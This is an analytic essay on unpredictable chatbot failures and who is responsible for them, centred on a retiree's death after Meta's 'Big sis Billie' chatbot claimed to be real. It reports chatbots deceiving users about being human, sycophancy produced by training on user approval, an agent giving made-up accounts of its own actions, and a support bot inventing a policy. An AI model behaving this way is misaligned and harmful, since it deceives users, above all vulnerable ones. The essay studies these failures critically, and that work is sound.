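# Unpredictable failures of deployed chatbots and who is responsible when vulnerable people are deceived

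## One death and the questions it raises

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Companies offer chatbots as assistants, tutors, customer-service clerks and companions, often inside the apps people already use to message friends. Chatbots sometimes fail in ways their makers did not predict, and some of these failures mislead or manipulate people who are old, ill, lonely or young. Criminals also use the technology to defraud people. Responsibility for the harm is a question for ethics and several branches of law, and by December 2026 courts and legislatures had settled only parts of it.

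One death in New Jersey raises most of these questions. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef, fell on the evening of 25 March 2025 while hurrying to catch a train to New York, and died three days later. He was going to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta ran on its Facebook Messenger service and that he took for a young woman. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the events from the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

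Wongbandue had to stop working after a stroke in 2017. Outside his family, Facebook became his main social outlet, and he often stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

His correspondence with Billie runs to about a thousand words. It began when he typed the letter "T", apparently by accident. At first he addressed Billie as a sister and suggested a visit. The replies were flirtatious from the start, according to his daughter Julie, although he never asked for romantic roleplay. He wrote in garbled messages that he had suffered a stroke, that he was confused, and that he liked her. When he wrote that he would not die before they met, the chatbot professed feelings "beyond just sisterly love".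 He suggested they wait and meet first. The chatbot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend and, when he proposed to travel instead, said it was a 20-minute drive away. He asked repeatedly whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave him an address, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

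A warning at the top of the chat read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate", but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" stayed visible in small type under the name. A blue check mark, which Meta says is a sign that a profile is authentic, also stayed visible beside the picture. A reader who knew what "AI" stood for had to weigh the label against the check mark and the chatbot's own assurances. Some readers would not have known what it stood for. Linda, a retired nurse, replied "It's a what?" when her daughter Julie later looked at the messages and told her that Billie was an AI.

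Linda had spent the day of the fall trying to keep her husband at home. She reminded him that he no longer knew anyone in the city, put Julie on the phone, took him along on an errand to the hardware store, and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police. According to the family, the officers said they could not stop him from leaving, but persuaded him to carry a tracking device in his jacket. The police did not answer Horwitz's questions. He left at 8:45 p.m., jogging with a roller bag. About half an hour later the tracker stopped beside a university parking lot, and its next update showed it outside a hospital emergency room. The family found Billie on his phone the following day, so none of the people who had argued with him had known about the chatbot.

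Meta declined to comment on the death and did not explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people or start romantic conversations. It did say that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", referring to the model and television personality with whom it had launched the character. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta characters. They still flirted, suggested meetings without prompting, and assured the reporter that they were real. Even if Meta could not have foreseen this behaviour in March, by the summer anyone could reproduce it by opening a chat.

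In January 2026 the company paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*), which would not have affected a man of 76. In November, *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) described Meta's Muse exchanging sexual messages while playing the part of real people. A user named Vanniall tested whether Muse would stop a fan scenario that pushed boundaries, and found that it encouraged her.

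### How a chatbot comes to write such things

A character like Billie runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. A developer sets those numbers by having the program repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. When a user sends a message, the model calculates the probability of each possible next word fragment. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice involves some chance, the same message can produce different replies.

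This loop doesn't check whether a statement is true unless the company has attached a separate tool, such as a web search. The address is probably an example of an unchecked statement. "123 Main Street" is a placeholder in many American forms and textbooks, which makes it a likely continuation of "My address is". The chatbot could produce it without anyone at Meta deciding to send a man there.

A freshly trained model can continue text in almost any voice. To make it Billie, a company gives it a persona: a name, a picture, a character and a manner of speaking. Much of the persona is usually written in a system prompt, a set of ordinary sentences that the software places before the conversation each time and that the user never sees. They might describe a warm older sister, ask for short replies and forbid certain subjects. The model continues the prompt and the conversation as one document.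 In most writing, a woman whose admirer asks if she is real will say yes, so a persona will tend to say the same unless the developer's training or the system prompt pushes the other way. Some of Billie's text was fixed in advance. The 2023 version and its successor both opened with "Hey! I'm Billie, your older sister and confidante".

Developers train a raw model on people's approval before releasing it as a product. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they like better, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A second model learns from these ratings to predict which replies people will favour, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This helps a great deal, since people tend to prefer answers that are clear and to the point. But they also like to hear that they are right, so the training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with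 and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* connects that update with cases in which ChatGPT reinforced negative emotions and delusional thoughts.

Julie Wongbandue thought the transcript showed Billie "giving him what he wants to hear". That explains part of the exchange, since he wanted to know that she was real and the reply reassured him. It doesn't explain the romance as well, because he had not requested it and at one point tried to slow it down. The flirting could have come from the hidden instructions, from the way Meta trained its characters, or simply from predicting how such a scene usually goes, and the transcript does not show which. But Horwitz reports that in the later tests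 the characters routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the user firmly refused, which suggests a general problem with the product more than a quirk of one conversation.

### The parties, and two ways of being deceived

Several parties are involved in an event like this. The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer puts the model into a product and offers it to the public. The platform is the service, such as a social network, on which users, advertisers or chatbots reach other people. Meta was all three. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025), one of the public records of the case, names it as both alleged developer and deployer. The user was Wongbandue. The entry also lists his family among those harmed, although none of them had ever talked to Billie.

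In other products, different companies fill these roles. A small firm may rent a model from a large one and sell it as a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or marketed for an ongoing personal relationship with its user. Someone else may write the persona. On Meta's platforms, for example, users make most of the characters by filling in a template that the company supplies.

Billie was an exception, because Meta created the character itself. Meta launched 28 such personas in the autumn of 2023 and, by Horwitz's account, dropped them within a year while keeping a variant of Billie on Messenger. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports that Meta removed the personas' profiles in January 2025, less than three months before the death. The uproar was about racial caricature, not lonely users. Still, Meta had reconsidered this small group of characters at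 least once and had left one of them running.

When Linda saw her husband packing, she guessed that someone was luring him into the city to rob him. Her guess was sensible, but the actual harm was of a different kind. The product itself misled Wongbandue, who was its user, and no human being intended him to believe in Billie's apartment. In a fraud, a criminal uses a product to mislead somebody else. The model does what the criminal asks, and the victim may never have been a customer of the company that built it. The standard form is the romance scam, in which a swindler builds a false intimate relationship to get money.

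The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints the reporters' winning articles, includes a case that shows each party's role in a fraud. A hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency investment to her friends. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had once worked with her, believed he was writing to a trusted friend and lost C$40,000. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it down, by which time at least four more of her military colleagues had lost money. The description of the case doesn't mention AI, and the fraud didn't need it, but a language model would let one swindler keep up many such conversations at once.

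The two situations can look identical to the person being deceived. *He travelled 2,000 km to meet the love of his life* (Ginzburg, 2026), a report in Hebrew, describes a 49-year-old Brazilian construction worker who fell in love with a woman he had met on social media, sold his property and set out to find her. When he arrived, he learned that she was a character made with AI. This was fraud if a swindler was running the character, but closer to what happened in New Jersey if the man had been writing to a companion product. In a fraud case, the questions for a company are how much help it gave the criminal and whether it could have stopped him, while in a companion product case they are what the company built and what it knew about its users.

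A platform can also fall somewhere in between. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company both profited from fraudulent advertisements and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). If the second allegation is true, Meta did more than distribute another party's deception.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Horwitz learned of the story from an email claiming that "Meta AI killed my relative", according to The New Daily's *How a flirty Meta AI chatbot led to grandfather's death* (2026). "Killed" could mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others: that the chatbot caused the death, that somebody at Meta is to blame for it, or that Meta legally owes the family something.

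Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference. Without the messages, Wongbandue had no reason to be near that parking lot at night. Julie claimed more narrowly that without the words "I am real" he would probably not have believed anyone was waiting for him. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a monitor whose software writes the explanations, likewise describes the chatbot as contributing directly to the death. The stroke, the darkness and his haste also contributed. Something can cause harm without being to blame for it, as when an icy pavement causes a fall.

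We can reasonably blame only someone who could have known better and acted otherwise, so a language model is a poor candidate, and the people who wrote the persona, approved the rules and set the priorities are better ones. Horwitz found that Meta's internal standards did not restrict its chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Two people familiar with the meetings told him that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made them boring. This is weaker evidence than the standards document, which Meta confirmed was authentic, because the sources are unnamed and the company had no comment. If the two people are right, the character's behaviour resulted partly from a choice about how much caution to give up.

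Legal responsibility depends on whether some rule gives the injured person a claim against a particular defendant, and on what that person can prove. Four bodies of law matter most here:

- Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead the public, in many cases whether or not they meant to.
- Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries that their defective products cause, sometimes without proof of carelessness.
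- Negligence law asks whether a company took reasonable care against harm of a kind it should have expected.
- Section 230, a US statute of 1996, gives online services immunity from liability for content that others supply.

A company can therefore be liable even if nobody there did anything blameworthy, and a blameworthy company can escape liability. Plaintiffs usually plead several legal theories together. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026), a law firm's announcement of a suit it helped bring, lists allegations of product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition. Courts have begun to let such claims proceed. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability and wrongful death claims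 against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her teenager's suicide. The ruling did not find the company liable.

The mother in that case argues that Section 230 does not apply to a chatbot. Congress wrote the statute for services that carry other people's words, but a chatbot itself wrote "I'm REAL" to Thongbue Wongbandue. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor whom Horwitz interviewed for a companion article on The Pulitzer Prizes page, made the same distinction between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. She thought the second was clearly a different question morally, but said that "legally we don't have the answers yet."

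## What incident records count and what they miss

Whether a company should have expected a death like Thongbue Wongbandue's depends partly on how often similar incidents had happened. No public authority keeps a full count. Researchers and regulators rely instead on incident databases, which volunteers, editors and software compile mostly from news reports. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and a repository called AIAAIC.

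### What counts as an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record what public sources allege and do not settle whether it is true. They decide whether a system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause, and an entry does not mean that anyone broke the law.

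A near harm is a chain of events that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. In the guide's example, a bank employee steps in as the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. If the product's own safeguard had stopped the scam, the editors would usually not count it. They use "issue" for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The AI Incident Database gives an article headlined "AI and deepfakes present new risks for internet relationships" as an example of something that is not an incident, because it described no specific case.

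The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss, is a hazard. The scam that the bank employee stopped is therefore an incident in one database and a hazard in the other. The paper includes psychological harm under health and financial loss under property, and it counts deliberate misuse. The definition, at least, covers both a lonely user's breakdown and a pensioner's stolen savings.

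The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository has a broader scope, since a controversy need not involve an injury. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) studied 202 privacy and ethics cases from the repository, including some that were only under government investigation or facing public criticism.

The databases also find their cases differently. AIAAIC is crowdsourced. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and human editors group reports of the same event under one number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submitted articles they had happened to read. At the time, the database held 1,460 incidents, compared with 9,218 incidents and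 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor.

The monitor is larger because software collects and labels the incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories about AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the monitor keeps the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles.

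### Two records of one death

The AI Incident Database dates the Wongbandue case to 25 March 2025, the day he fell, because its editors prefer the date of the event and use a publication date only as a last resort. They added the entry on 20 August, six days after Reuters published its investigation, and that article is the only report attached. The OECD entry is dated 14 August 2025, when the story broke, and lists dozens of articles, many of them plainly retelling the Reuters account. A researcher plotting incidents by month would therefore put the same death in March or August, depending on the source. Ranking cases by number of articles would make this one look minor in the AI Incident Database and major in the OECD's records.

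The entries also differ in how much they present as fact. The AI Incident Database's editors wrote "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout. The OECD's software gave a reason for calling the case an incident beside each article, and these reasons conflict. The reason beside a New York Post story says that the chatbot "malfunctioned" and directly caused the death, while the one beside an Economic Times story says that the chatbot's use contributed indirectly. The software had no evidence beyond the articles, so the difference comes from its wording. "Malfunctioned" is also a doubtful description of behaviour that Meta's internal standards did not restrict.

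### Counting chatbot-linked suicide and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested what such records can reveal about a trend. They compared how many conversations in 2024 and 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them, when US users sought support. They used a language model to help search both databases, then inspected the matches themselves.

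| Database | Full matches, 2024 | Full matches, 2025 | Individual cases, 2024 | Individual cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, US only | 8 | 77 | 1 | 3 |

The OECD's much bigger database yielded fewer separate cases than the small one. Its 77 matches came down to three once the researchers had removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and self-harm. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, so it is likely to record a later lawsuit or long feature as a new incident.

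Of the 12 matches in the AI Incident Database, six concerned individuals and three described safety tests. The other three were a warning from the American Psychological Association, an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms, and a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The search software assigned each entry a range for the number of harms, and its total for the year was between 10,014 and 110,025. The assessment of chatbot characters and the OpenAI statement account for almost all of that. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on the true harm, which works for named cases but not when software has converted a statistic about users in distress into a number of people harmed.

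Even an accurate count of reported incidents could rise without chatbots becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish how willing people are to report, how many people use the product (which they call exposure), and how often its use causes harm. Reporting changes with media interest as well as with events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted coverage into 14 themes, including child safety and health, and found that attention to some grew while attention to others came and went or declined.

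To get at the frequency of harm, Mengesha and colleagues left the databases and built an estimate from other figures:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, who rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up for rival chatbots using shares of web traffic, which gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
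3. They assumed that 0.15% of users each week had a conversation of the relevant kind, a share that OpenAI had published for its own product. This came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They estimated from OpenAI's published tests how often its models gave an undesired response: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

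Bad conversations rose from an estimated 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of about 1.7. The total number of conversations tripled, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating". Allowing for rough errors in each estimate, they gave that label a probability of 58.6% and gave 9.8% to the worse case, in which harm per use was also rising. They left the rest unclassified.

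The improvement depends entirely on OpenAI's tests, because the same 4 million and 12 million conversations go into both the harm and the exposure estimates, and only the failure rate in step four can change the ratio. OpenAI measured that rate on conversations it had selected as "challenging", so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that every rival improved on the same schedule as OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to character-based services, which are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users think. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, and its safety record could have worsened without changing the result.

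### From 0.15% to a number of people

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025. It is the share of weekly users whose conversations include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", as Mengesha and colleagues quote it. Of the 850 million weekly users that December, 0.15% is 1,275,000 people a week, about 230,000 of them in the United States. At the 300 million users of January 2025, the same share would have been 450,000, so the count could almost triple in a year with no change in how users feel or what the chatbot writes.

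Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 gives about 66 million user-weeks, which counts someone in crisis for two months eight or nine times. The number of different people over a year is more than 1.3 million and far less than 66 million, but the published share does not allow a closer estimate.

OpenAI has pointed out that rare signals are also hard to measure. If its detection method wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, it would still produce 850,000 false alarms a week, two-thirds of the total. A method that missed guarded or indirect remarks would instead produce an undercount.

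More importantly, counting signs of distress does not measure the harm a chatbot caused. People who are already suicidal write to chatbots, just as they call helplines, and many calls to a helpline don't show that it is dangerous. Some of these users may have got better help than they would have found elsewhere at night. To estimate the harm caused, a researcher would need to know what the chatbot replied, what the person did afterwards, and what similar people did without the chatbot. The 0.15% figure does show that OpenAI knew by October 2025 that very large numbers of people at risk of suicide were using its product. As of May 2026, Google had released no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

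### Harm to children, and what happened afterwards

Incident records are better suited to showing what kinds of harm become public. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly might have. They drew 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members independently assigned each case one type of harm to the child, one wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved.

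Harm to dignity and identity was the largest category, with 475 cases, 447 of which concerned sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Psychological harm followed with 409 cases, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking of what hurts children most. A fake nude image that circulates in a school is a discrete event that parents and police can act on, while growing dependence on a chatbot happens in private and can rarely be tied to a date.

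The researchers attributed 779 incidents to how people and organisations had deployed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to model behaviour and 59 to data handling. They conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate most of the documented harm. This is plausible, but it depends partly on how the categories are defined. The 779 include 146 cases of overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, among them the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. Where one company both trains and sells a chatbot, classifying a failure as "deployment" rather than "model" does not change who is responsible. The study did not record who the developer or deployer was, so its data cannot be used to divide blame between them.

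Its exact numbers also rest on coding that was not fully consistent. In a sample of 150 incidents, agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. Agreement on types of harm was somewhat better, at 0.73. The sources were mostly in English, and none includes a child's own account.

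*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined responses to incidents in the same databases. The researchers represented each of 9,705 entries by a single news article and used a language model to extract every reported response. The model found at least one in about 71% of the entries. The researchers sorted the responses using an existing list of measures for controlling AI risk, which they had to extend because it did not cover much of what they found. The categories they added, which include lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation, withdrawn features and outright denial, made up 37% of the labels in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and 42% in the OECD's monitor.

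A "response" in this study may therefore be something done to a company, such as the lawsuit parents brought against OpenAI over their teenager's suicide. Only 288 of almost 24,000 labels, or 1.2%, are for denial, but the rules for applying that label were strict. It did not cover companies that disputed technical claims while fixing something, or companies that raised their defence in court.

Using one article per entry keeps famous cases from dominating the results, but it can leave out later events. The article was the first one linked to the entry, and a newspaper investigation that reveals a death usually appears before anyone can report what the company did about it. The researchers did not remove cases that appeared in more than one database. A second model checked 375 of the extracted statements and judged 86.7% faithful to the article, with most errors in languages other than English.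 The data do not show whether promised changes happened or helped, and they omit repairs that companies made quietly.

### Who is missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Someone must notice the harm and recognise that an AI system played a part. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. The losses compound, so if half the cases that reached each of these six stages passed it, fewer than two in a hundred would enter the database.

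Wongbandue's death entered the record because his family found the messages on his phone and a relative wrote to a reporter. If he had lived alone, the record would probably show only that an old man fell in a car park. There would probably be no record at all if he had reached New York, found that the apartment did not exist and come home embarrassed. Falls, confusion and missed medicines have many ordinary explanations in old age, so relatives and doctors have little reason to look for a chatbot. The research has a similar gap for older users. Jiao and colleagues studied only minors. Mengesha and colleagues did not distinguish conversations by the user's age, and one survey they cite on the use of AI for mental health support included no one over 49.

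Fraud victims are hard to count for other reasons. Many are ashamed to come forward, and those who do may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to scams using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), they could not classify the trend. Criminals do not disclose which tools they use, and people who recognize an attempted scam seldom report it.

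Incident records can also miss private conversations that lead to no specific event, only to worse sleep, lost friends or a delusion that grows stronger over months. The user may not recognise these as harm. But the company holds the transcripts, and OpenAI's figure shows that a company can search its conversations for signs of trouble on a far larger scale than any outside database can match.

### What companies must report

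Few laws require companies to disclose what they find. Mengesha and colleagues identified three that, as of May 2026, specifically required reports of AI incidents.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest reporting rules. Providers and deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report them to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, according to the text quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). If a European user died as Wongbandue did, the death would meet that test, but no one would have to report it unless the chatbot was a high-risk system or ran on a model with systemic risk. The authorities don't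 have to combine or publish the reports.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a system, so a single pensioner's fall would not count. Neither law requires incident reports to be public.

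Other industries have gone further with incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical fields for lessons that the United States could apply to AI. The choices it covers include whether a regulator or another agency should receive reports, how serious an event must be before it has to be reported, and whether to collect near misses. Collecting near misses would matter a good deal for companion chatbots, because the same fault is present whether a user who sets out to meet one dies on the way or returns unharmed.

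## In what sense chatbot failures are unpredictable

When a company calls a chatbot's failure unpredictable, it may mean any of three things:

- An unpredictable instance: nobody could have known that this particular conversation would go wrong, although the company knows roughly how often such conversations do.
- An unmeasured rate: people knew that the failure could happen, but nobody had counted how often it did.
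- An unimagined kind: nobody had thought of the failure at all, so nobody looked for it.

One event can be unpredictable in more than one of these ways. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Matt Smith of the equity firm Rebellionaire gave a shopping list to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions such as placing orders. The agent bought 72 eggs, which were not on the list. When Smith demanded a reason, it suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. After he pointed out that there was no such line, it wrote that it had added them "without any reason". The agent generated both answers by the same process as the rest of its text, so neither is good evidence of what went wrong.

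Nobody could have predicted four cartons of eggs on that order, but unwanted groceries were already a known kind of error. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents in which chatbots and agents failed the people using or encountering them. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

### One failure in a million conversations

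Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and fails badly in one in a million of them. It will average 100 bad failures a day. If the failures are independent, the daily count will typically vary by about 10, the square root of the average, so it will fall between 80 and 120 on about 95% of days. The probability of a day with no bad failures is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

The company can expect about 36,500 bad conversations a year, but it can't tell which users will have them. A user who has one conversation a day faces a risk of about 1 in 2,700 of having a bad one that year, which is small enough to ignore when choosing an app. The traffic in this example is modest, since OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) refers to "hundreds of millions of safe interactions people have every day".

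Real failures are often not independent. Some users are far more likely than others to have the kind of conversation that goes wrong, and a software update can suddenly change the failure rate for everyone.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of ChatGPT in spring 2025 is the best-documented case of an update changing a chatbot's behaviour, because the company explained it in detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this sequence for the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT:

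1. OpenAI combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score replies during training. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
2. Automated tests of the new version generally looked good. A small number of users tried it, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.
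3. The company considered holding the update back on the strength of the testers' impressions. It decided to launch because the users' response had been positive.
4. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

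During those few days the chatbot did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's account it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required before a new version's release measured how often it occurred. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The testers' unease was a vague warning.

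The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI assesses such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, so its flattery could improve its results. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later called the launch "the wrong call", added tests for sycophancy, and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics are good.

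### Safeguards that weaken over long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive exchanges with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. After The New York Times reported on the suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in crisis (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*). In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

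OpenAI says only that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. This is probably because the model continues the whole conversation as one document. After several hundred messages in a particular mood, the most probable next reply is one that fits that mood, and a referral to a hotline fits less well than it would have at the start.

There had been a public warning two and a half years earlier, in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation and urged him to leave his wife. He repeatedly tried to bring it back to ordinary searches and could not. Wang and colleagues point out that the eventual remedy was a limit on session length, which users could not have imposed themselves during the exchange. The case showed that a long conversation could take a chatbot well outside its intended role, but it did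 not involve suicide, so it did not show that crisis safeguards in particular would weaken.

When OpenAI made its admission, the kind of failure was known, but the public had no figure for how often it happened. The Decoder later reported that after an update to GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, the share of acceptable responses in OpenAI's tests rose from 77% to 91% for conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency. OpenAI put reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%, which could still leave nearly one reply in twenty falling short.

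By May 2026 OpenAI was also dealing with risks that build up across separate chats. A user might show signs of distress on Monday and make a request on Thursday that seems harmless on its own. The company now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. It reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and readers can't tell how often a person in crisis would still get an unsafe response.

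### Invented policies and false claims to be human

Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, used a chatbot called "Sam" to answer customer support messages. In 2025 some customers asked about a bug that was logging them out. Sam replied that this was expected under a policy limiting each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy. According to Wang and colleagues, customers took the reply as an official statement and complained publicly, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions.

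The specific policy was unpredictable, but the kind of failure was not new. A Canadian tribunal had already ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Company rules are a common explanation for why something has stopped working, so a language model without access to the actual rules can easily invent one when a customer asks. A company could estimate how often this happens before launch by asking the chatbot a thousand questions about its policies and checking the answers. Errors can also cluster, as they did here when one bug sent many customers to the chatbot with the same question.

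Billie told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real, a failure that was even easier to test for. Someone at Meta could have asked the character whether it was real a hundred times in an afternoon and counted how often it said yes. But Meta's internal standards did not restrict such claims, so a tester who followed them would have had no reason to record the reply as an error or measure how often it occurred.

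Wang and colleagues classed 88 of their 695 incidents as cases in which people did not know they were dealing with an AI or misunderstood its role. In some of them, user-made characters on Meta's AI Studio offered therapy and invented licence numbers. In another case, a bot running on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, answered questions on Reddit for about a week, including some about suicide, and readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them. An engineer eventually identified the account as a bot, which none of the users it talked to had done.

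### A purpose the product was not built for

In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work. This comes closer than the other cases to a kind of failure nobody had imagined, because users gradually turned a general assistant into something like a counsellor.

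But OpenAI had imagined at least part of this. According to its August 2025 post, it began training its models not to give self-harm instructions in early 2023, so it had expected some users in crisis two years before it described personal advice as a recent development. Any change in what users wanted was also visible in their conversations. The company probably underestimated how many people would come to rely on ChatGPT in this way, but it could have measured that.

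A deployer can also give a general model a new purpose. Jiao and colleagues describe how a model that passes standard safety tests may later be used as a companion app, where the main protections for children are an age rating and a box asking the user's age. One of their cases is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added in 2023 to an app with many teenage users. It discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Snap did not have to guess who might use the chatbot, because it already had users' registered ages in its records.

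### An agent that gave out its user's address

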